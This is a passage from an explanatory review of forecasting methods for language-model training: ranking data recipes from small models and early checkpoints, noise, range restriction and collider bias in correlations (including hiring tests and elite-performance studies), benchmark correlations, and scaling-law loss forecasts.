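Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a more elaborate method. For each recipe, they fitted a scaling law to models of several sizes, used it to forecast the large model's loss, and converted that loss into a test score. None of the eight beat simple ranking for the same amount of computation. This is surprising because fitted curves, unlike a ranking at one size, can show one recipe overtaking another as models grow. The curves often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings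 from noise. Extrapolating a curve also magnifies small errors in the fitted points, which probably cancelled out the advantage.

In this study, ranking recipes by early checkpoints was as accurate as ranking them by smaller, fully trained models that used the same amount of computation. This supports using early checkpoints to choose between recipes.

The accuracy of the rankings depended heavily on the test. Scores from very small models were enough to rank recipes on ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, but on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rankings from even 1-billion-parameter models were little better than guessing until late in training. Rankings are more accurate when the differences between recipes' scores are large compared with the noise. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation between late checkpoints and found that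 this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with ranking accuracy. Neither the spread nor the noise predicted accuracy well on its own.

Developers can improve the ratio by changing how they score the test. Magnusson and colleagues ranked recipes by how many answers small models got right, and on two programming tests the rankings were barely better than chance. When they used the probability each model gave to the correct answer instead, the rankings were right about 80% of the time, but this didn't help on two mathematics tests. Patel and colleagues later scored small models on how well they predicted each token of expert-written solutions. This method ranked the same 25 recipes as accurately as direct testing did, with roughly 10,000 times less computation.

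### When the training settings favour one recipe

Rerunning the models can't correct an error that every run shares. Researchers usually train all the small models with identical settings to make the comparison fair, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this is unfair because each data recipe has its own best settings. Developers tune the settings to their chosen data before a large run, so researchers should use the small models to find the recipe that will do best after tuning.

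The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was the setting that mattered most. Wang and colleagues compared a public collection of web text with a version that had more of the repeated material removed. The original gave better results at one common learning rate, but the cleaned version did better at a slightly higher one.

A simplified calculation shows how the learning rate can change which of two training recipes does better. One training step with learning rate *η* lowers the loss by roughly *aη* − *bη*². The first term depends on how well the training data matches the test text, and the second on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose one recipe has *a* = 10 and *b* = 400, and another has *a* = 8 and *b* = 100. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first recipe lowers the loss by 0.0096 and the second by 0.0079. At 0.01, the first lowers it by 0.06 and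 the second by 0.07. At very low learning rates the squared term almost vanishes, so the ranking depends on how well the training data matches the test text.

Wang and colleagues trained their small models at much lower learning rates than usual. They tested 23 recipes on models of up to 1 billion parameters and tuned the large models separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small-model and large-model results across the recipes was below 0.75. At learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model they tried. They recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They also proved, for a much simpler kind of model, that sufficiently low rates preserve the correct order of the recipes as the model gets wider.

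The fix is useful only for ranking recipes. A small model trained this slowly learns much less from the same data, so its score is a poor guide to the large model's eventual capabilities. Wang and colleagues also point out that the DataDecide models used the same settings for every recipe. The 80% figure may therefore overstate how often a developer who tunes the large run would find the best recipe by using small models.

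### Reducing the noise

The remedy that takes the least extra compute is to average the scores of several late checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both small and large models, the share of recipe pairs ranked correctly on the average of 30 tests rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. A running average also gave better rankings than the latest checkpoint when they stopped runs early. The gain is small because neighbouring checkpoints share the same starting parameters and data order, so averaging can't remove the variation these cause. Averaging also has a drawback for threshold forecasts, because the average of a model's recent scores is lower than its current ability while it is improving quickly.

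Repeating whole training runs removes more of the luck and can settle a comparison. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two collections of web text. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, and the worst run on the better collection beat the best run on the other. The original comparison, with one run per collection, had shown a gap of 0.0140, slightly more than the 0.0123 between the averages.

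Other effects are less reliable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes models trained first on artificial symbol sequences and then on ordinary text. It reports single runs for most experiments because of the cost, but uses three seeds for one important comparison. A small gain in recalling text word for word appeared with two of the seeds and reversed with the third.

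A reasonable rule, used in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), is to accept a difference between two models only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two reruns. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so the gap must be at least 5.7 points. Averaging three runs of each model lowers this threshold to 3.3 points.

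Developers can rarely afford to repeat their largest runs, so they often measure the noise on small models, as ReScraper did. This is risky if large models are less stable. In PolyPythias, tests on the four smaller sizes would have missed both failures that occurred at the largest size.

The remaining remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average by multiplying its lead over the average by its reliability. This matters most when some recipes have had more runs than others. With the invented figures above, a single run has a reliability of 0.5, so a five-point lead becomes an expected true lead of 2.5. Averaging three runs raises the reliability to 0.75, so a four-point lead becomes an expected true lead of 3.0. The recipe with three runs is therefore the better choice, even though its measured score is lower.

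### A low early score is no reassurance

Regression to the mean concerns a model's position relative to others, and its absolute ability normally keeps rising with training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy generally increased over the course of training. Their smaller models lost some accuracy between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps, but the 410-million-parameter models generally did not. To forecast an actual score, developers have to add the growth back:

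expected final score = average final score + correlation × standard deviation of final scores × early standard score

In the invented example of five models at the start, model A had the lowest early score, 14 points, which was 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The final scores averaged 50, which was also the capability threshold, and had a standard deviation of 8. The forecast for model A depends on how well the early test predicts the final one:

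| Correlation between early and final scores | Forecast for model A | Chance of reaching 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 38.3 | Almost none |
| 0.8 | 40.4 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 42.8 | 13% |
| 0 | 50.0 | 50% |

The chances assume that scores follow a bell curve, and the forecasts assume that the developer already knows the average final score. Because of regression to the mean, low early scorers tend to rise just as high ones tend to fall, so a low score is less reassuring when the early test is noisier.

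## What happens when only the best are studied?

A forecast that multiplies an early score by a correlation depends on that correlation being accurate, and a correlation always describes a particular group. A correlation measured only among Olympic athletes, recently hired employees or the most advanced AI models will usually differ from the one in the whole population, sometimes even in sign.

### How a narrow range weakens a correlation

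Suppose a company's entrance test has a correlation of 0.70 with later job performance among everyone who applies. The company hires only high scorers, so its employees' test scores vary much less than the applicants'. If their standard deviation is 40% as large, the correlation among employees will be only about 0.37, even though the test hasn't changed. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

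The calculation is short. Among applicants, the test accounts for 0.49 of the variance in job performance (0.70 squared) and everything else accounts for 0.51. Among employees, the first part shrinks by a factor of 0.4 squared, to 0.078, while the second stays at 0.51. The test now accounts for 0.078 out of a total of 0.588, or 13%, and the square root of that is 0.37. Psychologists know the general formula as Thorndike's Case 2:

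restricted correlation = *r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation in the full group and *u* is the restricted standard deviation divided by the full one. The same formula corrects a restricted correlation if *r* is the employees' correlation and 1/*u* replaces *u*. With *r* = 0.37 and 1/*u* = 2.5, the corrected correlation is 0.70.

A spread of 40% is not extreme. If scores follow a bell curve, hiring the top half of applicants reduces the standard deviation to about 60% of its full value, and hiring the top tenth reduces it to about 41%. Kell and Wai warn in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that studies of experts can miss real links between traits and skill because of this reduced spread. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth partly avoided the problem by giving the children a test hard enough to spread their scores out again.

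The formula assumes that a straight line relates the two measures and that the scatter around the line is the same at every level. It also needs the spread in the full group, which researchers often don't know.

### The dispute over hiring tests

For more than two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general ability tests and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. They had corrected it for range restriction and for errors in measuring job performance. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that such corrections had been far too large, and admitted that they had used and taught the faulty methods themselves.

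The argument depends on how the studies chose people. In a predictive study, a company tests applicants and later measures the performance of those it hired. If it used the test to choose them, their scores have a much narrower spread than the applicants' scores, and the correction for this should be large. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already work at the company. Those employees probably got their jobs through an interview or another method only loosely related to the test, so their scores are almost as spread out as the applicants'.

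Suppose the company hired the top half of applicants by interview, and interview ratings correlate 0.5 with test scores, the highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between two different kinds of hiring method. The standard deviation of the employees' test scores would still be about 92% of that for all applicants. If the test correlates 0.25 with job performance among these employees, the proper correction raises that to 0.27. The correction for people hired directly on the test would raise it to 0.40.

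About 80% of the studies in these summaries were concurrent, but only predictive studies could supply the spread of applicants' scores, so researchers had taken large correction factors from a minority of studies and applied them to all. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the revised correlation for ability tests at 0.31 and lists a later update of 0.23. When squared, these correlations imply that ability tests account for 10% and 5% of the differences in job performance, compared with 26% under the old estimate. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, moved to the top of the ranking at 0.42.

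Other psychologists objected. Cucina (2023) traced the controversy to the test-battery studies behind the 0.51 figure and argued that a much lower value leads to paradoxes. Ones and Viswesvaran, and Oh and colleagues, disputed the claim that corrections from applicant studies can't be assumed to hold for existing employees. Critics also point out that several kinds of selection act on employees at once, so an uncorrected figure is probably too low.

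Sackett's team accepts part of this. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, they agree that a correlation in a selected group underestimates the correlation among applicants, and in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* they endorse correction whenever the necessary information is available. They object to guessing the applicants' spread when it is unknown. That seems right, but it means their uncorrected figures are better read as low estimates than as true values.

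### Are early stars and later stars the same people?

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and famous composers. It claimed that young stars and adult stars are nearly 90% different people, and that among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had performed worse when young than the others. These claims seem to undermine early prediction altogether.

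The evidence for the first claim is best in sport. A meta-analysis of more than 50,000 athletes found that 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors did not reach that level as adults. Looking backwards, 72% of adult internationals had not been junior internationals. Güllich and colleagues combined the two figures with this formula:

share identical = *p* / (1 + *p* × (1 − *q*) / *q*)

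Here *p* is the share of early stars who became adult stars (0.18) and *q* is the share of adult stars who had been early stars (0.28). The result is about 12%, while the review reports 13%, presumably from unrounded data. The formula simplifies to the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. This measure makes an overlap look small. For example, if half of the early stars became adult stars and half of the adult stars had been early stars, the groups would count as 67% different.

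Groups like these can have few members in common even when early scores are good predictors. If two tests have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example of regression to the mean, about 90% of the people who reach the top 1% on either test will do so on only one. But someone in the top 1% on the first test is more than twenty times as likely as someone outside it to be in the top 1% on the second.

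Some of the review's other comparisons could never have shown much overlap. The top 1% of children on ability tests and the top 5% of adult earners were 99% different, meaning they overlapped by 1%. Because the second group is five times as large, the overlap would have been only 20% even if every one of those children had become a top earner. But picking children at random would have given an overlap of about 0.8%, so a figure rounded to 1% doesn't show that the childhood test identified high earners at all.

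### Why most adult stars come from the ordinary group

The base rate is how common an outcome is before any test result is known, and here very few athletes are early stars. If 1,000 out of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally as juniors, the rates in the meta-analysis imply that 180 of them will reach the same level as adults. Those 180 make up 28% of all adult internationals, so about 463 others must come from the remaining 99,000.

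| | Junior internationals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Young athletes | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Later adult internationals | 180 | 463 |
| Success rate | 18% | 0.47% |

Most adult internationals come from the ordinary group because it is so much larger, just as most patent holders were not exceptional scorers as children. Güllich and colleagues report that, in seven samples with 1.8 million people, the odds of becoming an adult international were 49 times as high for junior internationals as for other athletes. In the invented population above, they are about 47 times as high.

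The computer scientist Alex Dimakis complained that the review mentions this advantage in its technical discussion but not in its abstract or conclusions. The statistician Andrew Gelman quoted him approvingly in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of statistical fallacies*, but conceded in a postscript that the criticism was somewhat unfair because the descriptive results are correct.

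The disagreement matters most for the review's advice. Güllich and colleagues call top early performance "not a sensible selection criterion" for training programmes, and recommend looking for children who are above average but not at the top. But if a federation can support 1,000 athletes, choosing junior internationals will give it 180 future adult internationals. To do better, it would need to pick 1,000 others with a success rate above 18%, from a group whose overall rate is under half a percent. Experience in several sports may help to identify them, but nobody has shown that it helps that much. Selecting only junior internationals would still, like Terman's cut-off, turn away people who go on to succeed, in this case 72% of future adult internationals.

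### How selection can reverse a correlation

The review's second claim is about differences among the best adults. World-class athletes had performed worse as teenagers than athletes who peaked at national level. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry ranked lower by citations early in their careers than nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three were rated 48 points higher at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points lower at age 14. Güllich and colleagues also found that the best adults had practised their own discipline less and other disciplines more, the opposite of the pattern among successful juniors.

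The Danish blog post *Selektions bias* quotes Michel Nivard's reply that the negative relation is "the mechanical consequence of selection". Dimakis made the same objection with an example about actors. If good looks and acting talent are unrelated, but nobody becomes a successful actor without a lot of one or the other, then the less attractive successful actors will tend to be more talented, because people with neither never got into the group. Statisticians call this collider bias, since two causes "collide" in the outcome that decides who gets studied. Dimakis used an older name, Berkson's paradox.

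The effect can be calculated. Suppose early and adult performance have a correlation *r* in the whole population and equal spreads, and researchers study only people whose two scores add up to a high total. This selection narrows the spread of the total to a fraction *u* of its full value, but has no effect on the spread of the difference between the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation in the selected group is:

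(*u*² × (1 + *r*) − (1 − *r*)) / (*u*² × (1 + *r*) + (1 − *r*))

With a true correlation of 0.50, the three ways of choosing people give very different answers:

| People studied | Correlation between early and adult performance |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top tenth on adult performance | 0.23 |
| Top tenth on the total of both | −0.33 |

The middle row shows ordinary range restriction, which weakens the correlation without reversing it. The correlation becomes negative only when selection also depends on early performance. This is a problem for the critics, because Güllich and colleagues mostly grouped people by what they achieved as adults. Under the bell-curve assumptions, people selected only for their adult performance would still show a positive correlation.

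Güllich and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, arguing in the review that range restriction and regression to the mean can't explain a negative correlation, or predictors that have opposite signs for juniors and adults. They are right about the negative correlation, but collider bias can produce one, and their argument doesn't rule it out.

Early performance could have affected who was available to study. Sports academies pick teenagers on their results and coach them, so some may reach national level because of that early support. A teenager without that help may stay in the sport only by improving unusually fast. Nominators choose Nobel Prize candidates partly by reputation, which depends on a scientist's early work as well as on the discovery that might win. No one has measured either mechanism well enough to say how much of the review's pattern it explains.

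*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a 2026 preprint, tested the idea with simulations and with longitudinal data from chess and athletics. Selection alone could make useful predictors look weaker or reverse their apparent effect. The size of the distortion depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined elite performance. The pattern in the review is therefore not good evidence that the route to excellence changes near the top, although it may still change.

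The pattern could also be real. Suppose athletes who specialise early have an average adult performance of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while those who specialise late have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The two groups are equally likely to reach a score of 3, but a late specialist is about 13 times as likely to reach 5. Early success would then be a good sign for most purposes, but a bad one for predicting world champions. To distinguish this from collider bias, researchers need to follow whole groups of children over time, including those who drop out.

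The effects are also modest, and the chess estimate is imprecise. World-class athletes reached early milestones 0.43 standard deviations later than national-class athletes. If the ages follow bell curves, a randomly chosen world-class athlete reached them later than a randomly chosen national-class athlete about 62% of the time. The chess evidence compares just 15 players with nine. The review reports a difference of 0.56 standard deviations in the age at which they became grandmasters, but with so few players the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.4.

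The findings that most adult stars were not early stars and that early stars had a large advantage still hold despite the criticism. The claim that slower early progress helps people reach the top remains unproven, as does the review's suggestion that its principles may be universal. Gelman was still sceptical of that suggestion after his concession.

### Model size and the correlation between benchmarks

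AI researchers often have the opposite problem to range restriction. The models they compare range from a few hundred million parameters to hundreds of billions, and the large ones do better at almost everything, so almost any two tests will seem closely related.

Thorndike's formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.40 among models of similar ability. In a collection where scores on the first test are five times as spread out, the correlation will be 0.91. A developer who reads in a paper that an easy coding test correlates at 0.91 with a hard one may expect the easy test to distinguish between this year's best models, but the correlation among models that similar is only 0.40.

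Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how much model size contributes to the correlations between tasks. He used scores on 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. He then fitted a curve relating each task's scores to the number of parameters and removed that trend from the scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative.

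A rough calculation shows why the fall wasn't larger. If size accounts for a third of the variation in each of two tasks, it contributes 0.33 to a correlation of 0.64. Dividing the remaining 0.31 by the two-thirds of the variation that size doesn't explain gives a correlation of 0.46 among models of the same size. These models still differ in their data and training, and some are better than others at most tasks.

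Kearns also used factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to find a small number of hidden abilities behind many test scores. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size alone accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor, which is a reason not to call it general intelligence. When Kearns included size in the analysis and used a curve instead of a straight line to relate ability to scores, two large factors replaced the dominant one, with 41% and 36%. Most of the change seems to have come from the curve, since a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split.

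His forecasting test is more directly relevant to developers. For each task, he fitted three methods to the lowest 80% of scores and used them to predict the highest 20%. All three were less accurate, on average, on the high scores than on the lower ones. The method that used only model size did worst, and its average squared error roughly doubled, from 1.70 to 3.56. His own method had an error of 1.16 on the high scores, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that also uses scores on other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

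Whether to remove the effect of size depends on the forecast. In a small-to-large forecast, size is a legitimate predictor because the developer knows how large the next model will be. But size is no help in comparing two models of the same size, or two checkpoints from one run. For those comparisons, the developer needs correlations measured among models of similar size.

### Do the correlations shrink among frontier models?

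Developers of the most advanced models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. He took a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which listed scores for the same model separately at different reasoning settings. He kept 421 of these configurations and 12 benchmarks, including four "economic" tests meant to resemble paid professional work. His main analyses used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

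The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, higher than in Kearns's collection, and every pair was positively correlated. Range restriction would normally weaken the correlations, but a leaderboard of frontier models can still cover a wide range of ability, because it includes models from different dates and the field moves quickly. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When he removed the effect of date from every benchmark, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the fall was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

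Zhu then asked whether the economic benchmarks measure anything the other benchmarks don't, and two reasonable tests gave different answers. The first was structural and checked whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor. After adjusting for date, they did not. The second was predictive. Zhu hid one benchmark and forecast its scores from the other 11. When the hidden benchmark was economic, the average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and a three-factor profile accounted for 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear with the simple linear methods that fitted best, though it reversed with methods based on decision trees.

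The tests give different results because they have different standards. A separate factor has to stand out from random noise, which is hard with 96 configurations, while detecting a slightly better forecast takes far less data. The detailed profile also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks, so its benefit wasn't unique to economic tasks. The predictive test is more useful to a developer because it measures forecast error directly.

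The 77% would be lower for a group of close competitors. If their average scores had 40% of the spread in Zhu's sample, Thorndike's formula gives about 35%. Zhu did not measure this lower figure, and the calculation assumes that the scatter stays the same among the best models. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release period, which removes the time trend but leaves fewer models to study.

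### Which models do researchers get to see?

Collider bias can arise among AI models too, because developers don't release everything they train. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidates whose coding and biology scores have a correlation of 0.50, and releases the ten with the best combined score. The expected correlation among the released models is about −0.33, as in the table for human performance. An outsider might conclude that getting better at coding makes a model worse at biology, and take a high coding score as evidence that a new model is less dangerous. But among the 90 unreleased models, the two scores would be positively correlated.

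Zhu's positive correlations suggest that selection has not reversed the relations between public benchmarks, though it may have weakened them. His sample was also selected, since only 96 of the 421 configurations had scores on every test, and he limits his conclusions to those 96. Unlike outsiders, developers can include abandoned runs and rejected candidates when they calculate how well an early test predicts a later one. They should do so because the next model they forecast will not yet have passed any selection.

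### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test can restrict the range of scores even when the models differ greatly. If every model gets nearly everything right, their scores bunch together at the top and the small differences between them are mostly noise. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues, which found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated in this way, older ones more often than newer ones.

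Early checkpoints more often have the opposite problem. Suppose models take a test of 200 hard questions, and their true success rates average 0.55% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The average model will get about one question right. Measured in questions, the real differences between models have a variance of 0.36, and chance adds about 1.1. Real differences therefore make up only a quarter of the total variance, so the test's reliability is 0.25. Even if true early ability predicts a later outcome perfectly, the correlation between these scores and that outcome can't be higher than 0.5, the square root of the reliability.

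Thorndike's correction can't fix this because it assumes that the same straight line holds across the whole range, and scores near zero stay almost flat while the underlying ability grows. A model whose success rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1% has improved tenfold, but it will most likely score zero out of 200 both times. Even a true success rate of 1.5% would produce a score of zero about one time in 20. Easier questions on the same subject would spread out the early models' scores, but the developer would then have to show that success on the easy questions predicts success on the hard ones.

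## How well can the loss of a finished model be forecast?

Pretraining loss improves measurably from early in training, unlike scores on a test that is too hard. Developers forecast the final loss either by fitting a scaling law to small, finished models and extending it to a large one, or by using the first part of a training run to forecast the end of the same run.

### The formula

Most forecasters use a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) popularised in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

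loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from limited training data.

To estimate the five constants, forecasters train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data and record each one's final loss. They then search for the constants that make the formula best fit those losses. Hoffmann and colleagues gave outliers less weight and ran the search from many starting points, because a single search can settle on constants that fit poorly. To forecast the large model's loss, forecasters put its planned size and amount of data into the formula.

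Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 of Hoffmann's more than 400 models:

loss = 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. For one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. The floor of 1.817 makes up more than nine-tenths of the larger model's loss.

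Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. If a developer always splits this compute optimally between model size and data, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −*αβ*/(*α* + *β*), or about −0.18 with these constants. Each hundredfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss above the floor by the same fraction.

Suppose the floor is 1.8, a small model has a loss of 2.8, and a model trained with a hundred times the compute has a loss of 2.4. The loss above the floor has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6. Another hundredfold increase in compute should multiply the loss above the floor by 0.6 again, which gives 0.36 and a total loss of 2.16.

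### When the floor is wrong

Forecasters can't observe the floor directly, so they have to infer it from how the curve flattens. The table uses the same two losses, 2.8 and 2.4, with four different assumptions about the floor. The last three columns show the forecast after further increases in compute.

| Assumed floor | 100 times more | 10,000 times more | 1,000,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
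| 0 | 2.06 | 1.76 | 1.51 |
| 1.5 | 2.12 | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| 1.8 | 2.16 | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| 2.0 | 2.20 | 2.10 | 2.05 |

If the floor is between 1.5 and 2.0, the uncertainty in the predicted loss is 0.08 after one more hundredfold increase in compute, but 0.25 after a millionfold increase. Training a third model between the first two doesn't help much. At ten times the smallest model's compute, floors of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 imply losses of 2.582, 2.575 and 2.566, so the forecaster would need to measure the loss to within a few thousandths to tell them apart.

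Hoffmann and colleagues misjudged the floor in this way, putting it at 1.69 instead of the refit's 1.82, because their fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. For the model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both sets of constants give almost exactly the same loss, 2.53. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original constants give 1.79 and the refit gives 1.88. The original forecast is below the refit's floor, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute could achieve it with that kind of model and data.

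### Kaplan, Hoffmann and GPT-4

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. Their law for compute set no minimum loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives the law's exponent as 0.050, which means that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models, using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data.

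Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion after training models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and performed better on a wide range of tests.

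*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that training by Kaplan's rule took 1.75 times as much compute as training by Hoffmann's to reach the same loss at the scale of GPT-2, and four times as much at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, however much data it received, and read off losses partway through these runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of their models were also very small. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced the discrepancy to other choices, including how the researchers counted parameters, how slowly they raised the learning rate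 at the start, and whether they tuned the settings separately for each model size. They also found that the loss curve has the kind of bend a floor produces, where Kaplan's team had reported an almost perfect power law.

The best-known successful forecast is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on text from its internal codebase. The forecast used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. The result is impressive, but one published success isn't enough to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

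### How far can the curve be extended?

A forecast is more convincing if its makers publish it before they know the result. The Marin project, which develops language models openly, did this for its Delphi models. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of those models, the team predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens to within 0.2%. The forecast needed 300 times less compute than training that model.

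Percentage errors in loss understate how far off a forecast is, because most of the loss is the floor. In the refitted formula, the 70-billion-parameter model is only 0.157 above the floor. A loss 0.2% lower than forecast would be equivalent to training it with about 15% more compute than planned. An error of 1% would be equivalent to doubling the compute, so a forecast that misses by that much could misjudge the model considerably. The Delphi forecast is still very good by this standard.

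Li and Maddison (2026) had less success with Hoffmann's formula. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, they fitted it to all the available Hoffmann data and found that it matched well, even for the largest models. But when they fitted it only to the low-compute runs and used it to forecast the losses of runs with up to 50 times as much compute, the forecasts were noticeably worse, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. A close fit to existing results is therefore weak evidence that a formula will forecast well.

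Their alternative has seven constants instead of five. It describes training as a noisy descent into a many-dimensional bowl, and adds a term for the randomness of learning from small batches of text. This lets it predict the effect of changing the batch size, which Hoffmann's formula leaves out. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, it forecast losses better than Hoffmann's formula at up to 1,000 times the compute used for fitting.

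Published margins of error can be far too narrow. Hoffmann's team reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. The fitting program's early stop also caused this error. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in simulations that when forecasters extrapolate, standard confidence intervals also contain the true loss less often than they should. Forecasters can check for this by leaving their largest available models out of the fit and measuring how far off the predictions for those models are.

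Even this check can't rule out a change beyond the largest model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that they aren't mathematical guarantees and may break down beyond current experience.

### Small models need the most tuning

Forecasting from very small models would take much less compute, but many researchers consider scaling laws based on models below 100 million parameters unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the laws hold at these sizes, and that researchers miss them by tuning the models too little.

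In one study, researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked the laws on models of 67 million to 134 million, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size, they trained models with many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and used the best results for the fit.

| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
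| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak forecasts |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need so many attempts because few of their configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character (another unit of loss) of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random attempts, the chance that at least one comes this close is therefore about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. The smaller model needs 16 attempts to reach 73%.

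Poor tuning can also bias the forecast. If the smallest models are the worst tuned, their losses are too high, so the fitted curve falls too steeply and the forecast loss for the large model is too low.

The number of settings that matter also falls as models grow. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the expected tuning error shrinks in proportion to *M*^(−2/*h*), where *M* is the number of random attempts and *h* is the effective number of settings. Making four times as many attempts halves the error if *h* is 4 and divides it by 16 if *h* is 1. For their larger models, *h* fell to about 1.

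Other choices mattered less. The law was recognisable however the researchers counted parameters, and even when they didn't lower the learning rate at the end of each run. Lowering it did, however, cut the squared error on the test models by 98%. Choosing the best settings separately for each combination of model size and amount of data cut the squared error by half.

Researchers can make hundreds of attempts at this scale. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, so one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. A 4-million-parameter model trains in less than an hour on a single chip.

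Extensive tuning didn't make estimates of the floor reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws, each to 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws gave similar forecasts near the data, but their floors differed widely, so the forecasts diverged farther from it. The largest test model was only eight times the size of the largest model in the fit and used about 64 times the compute. The results therefore support moderate extrapolation, but not extrapolation from a 34-million-parameter model to a frontier one.

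The choice of floor can also change which of two designs looks better. The team compared two places to put normalisation layers, which keep a model's internal signals at a steady scale. Putting them before each main block gave lower losses over the sizes tested. When the team fitted a separate floor to each design, the extended curves eventually crossed, and the other design had the lower predicted loss. When they assumed a shared floor, there was no reversal. They chose the design that was easier to tune and did better near the sizes tested. This was sensible because the predicted reversal depended on a floor they couldn't measure.

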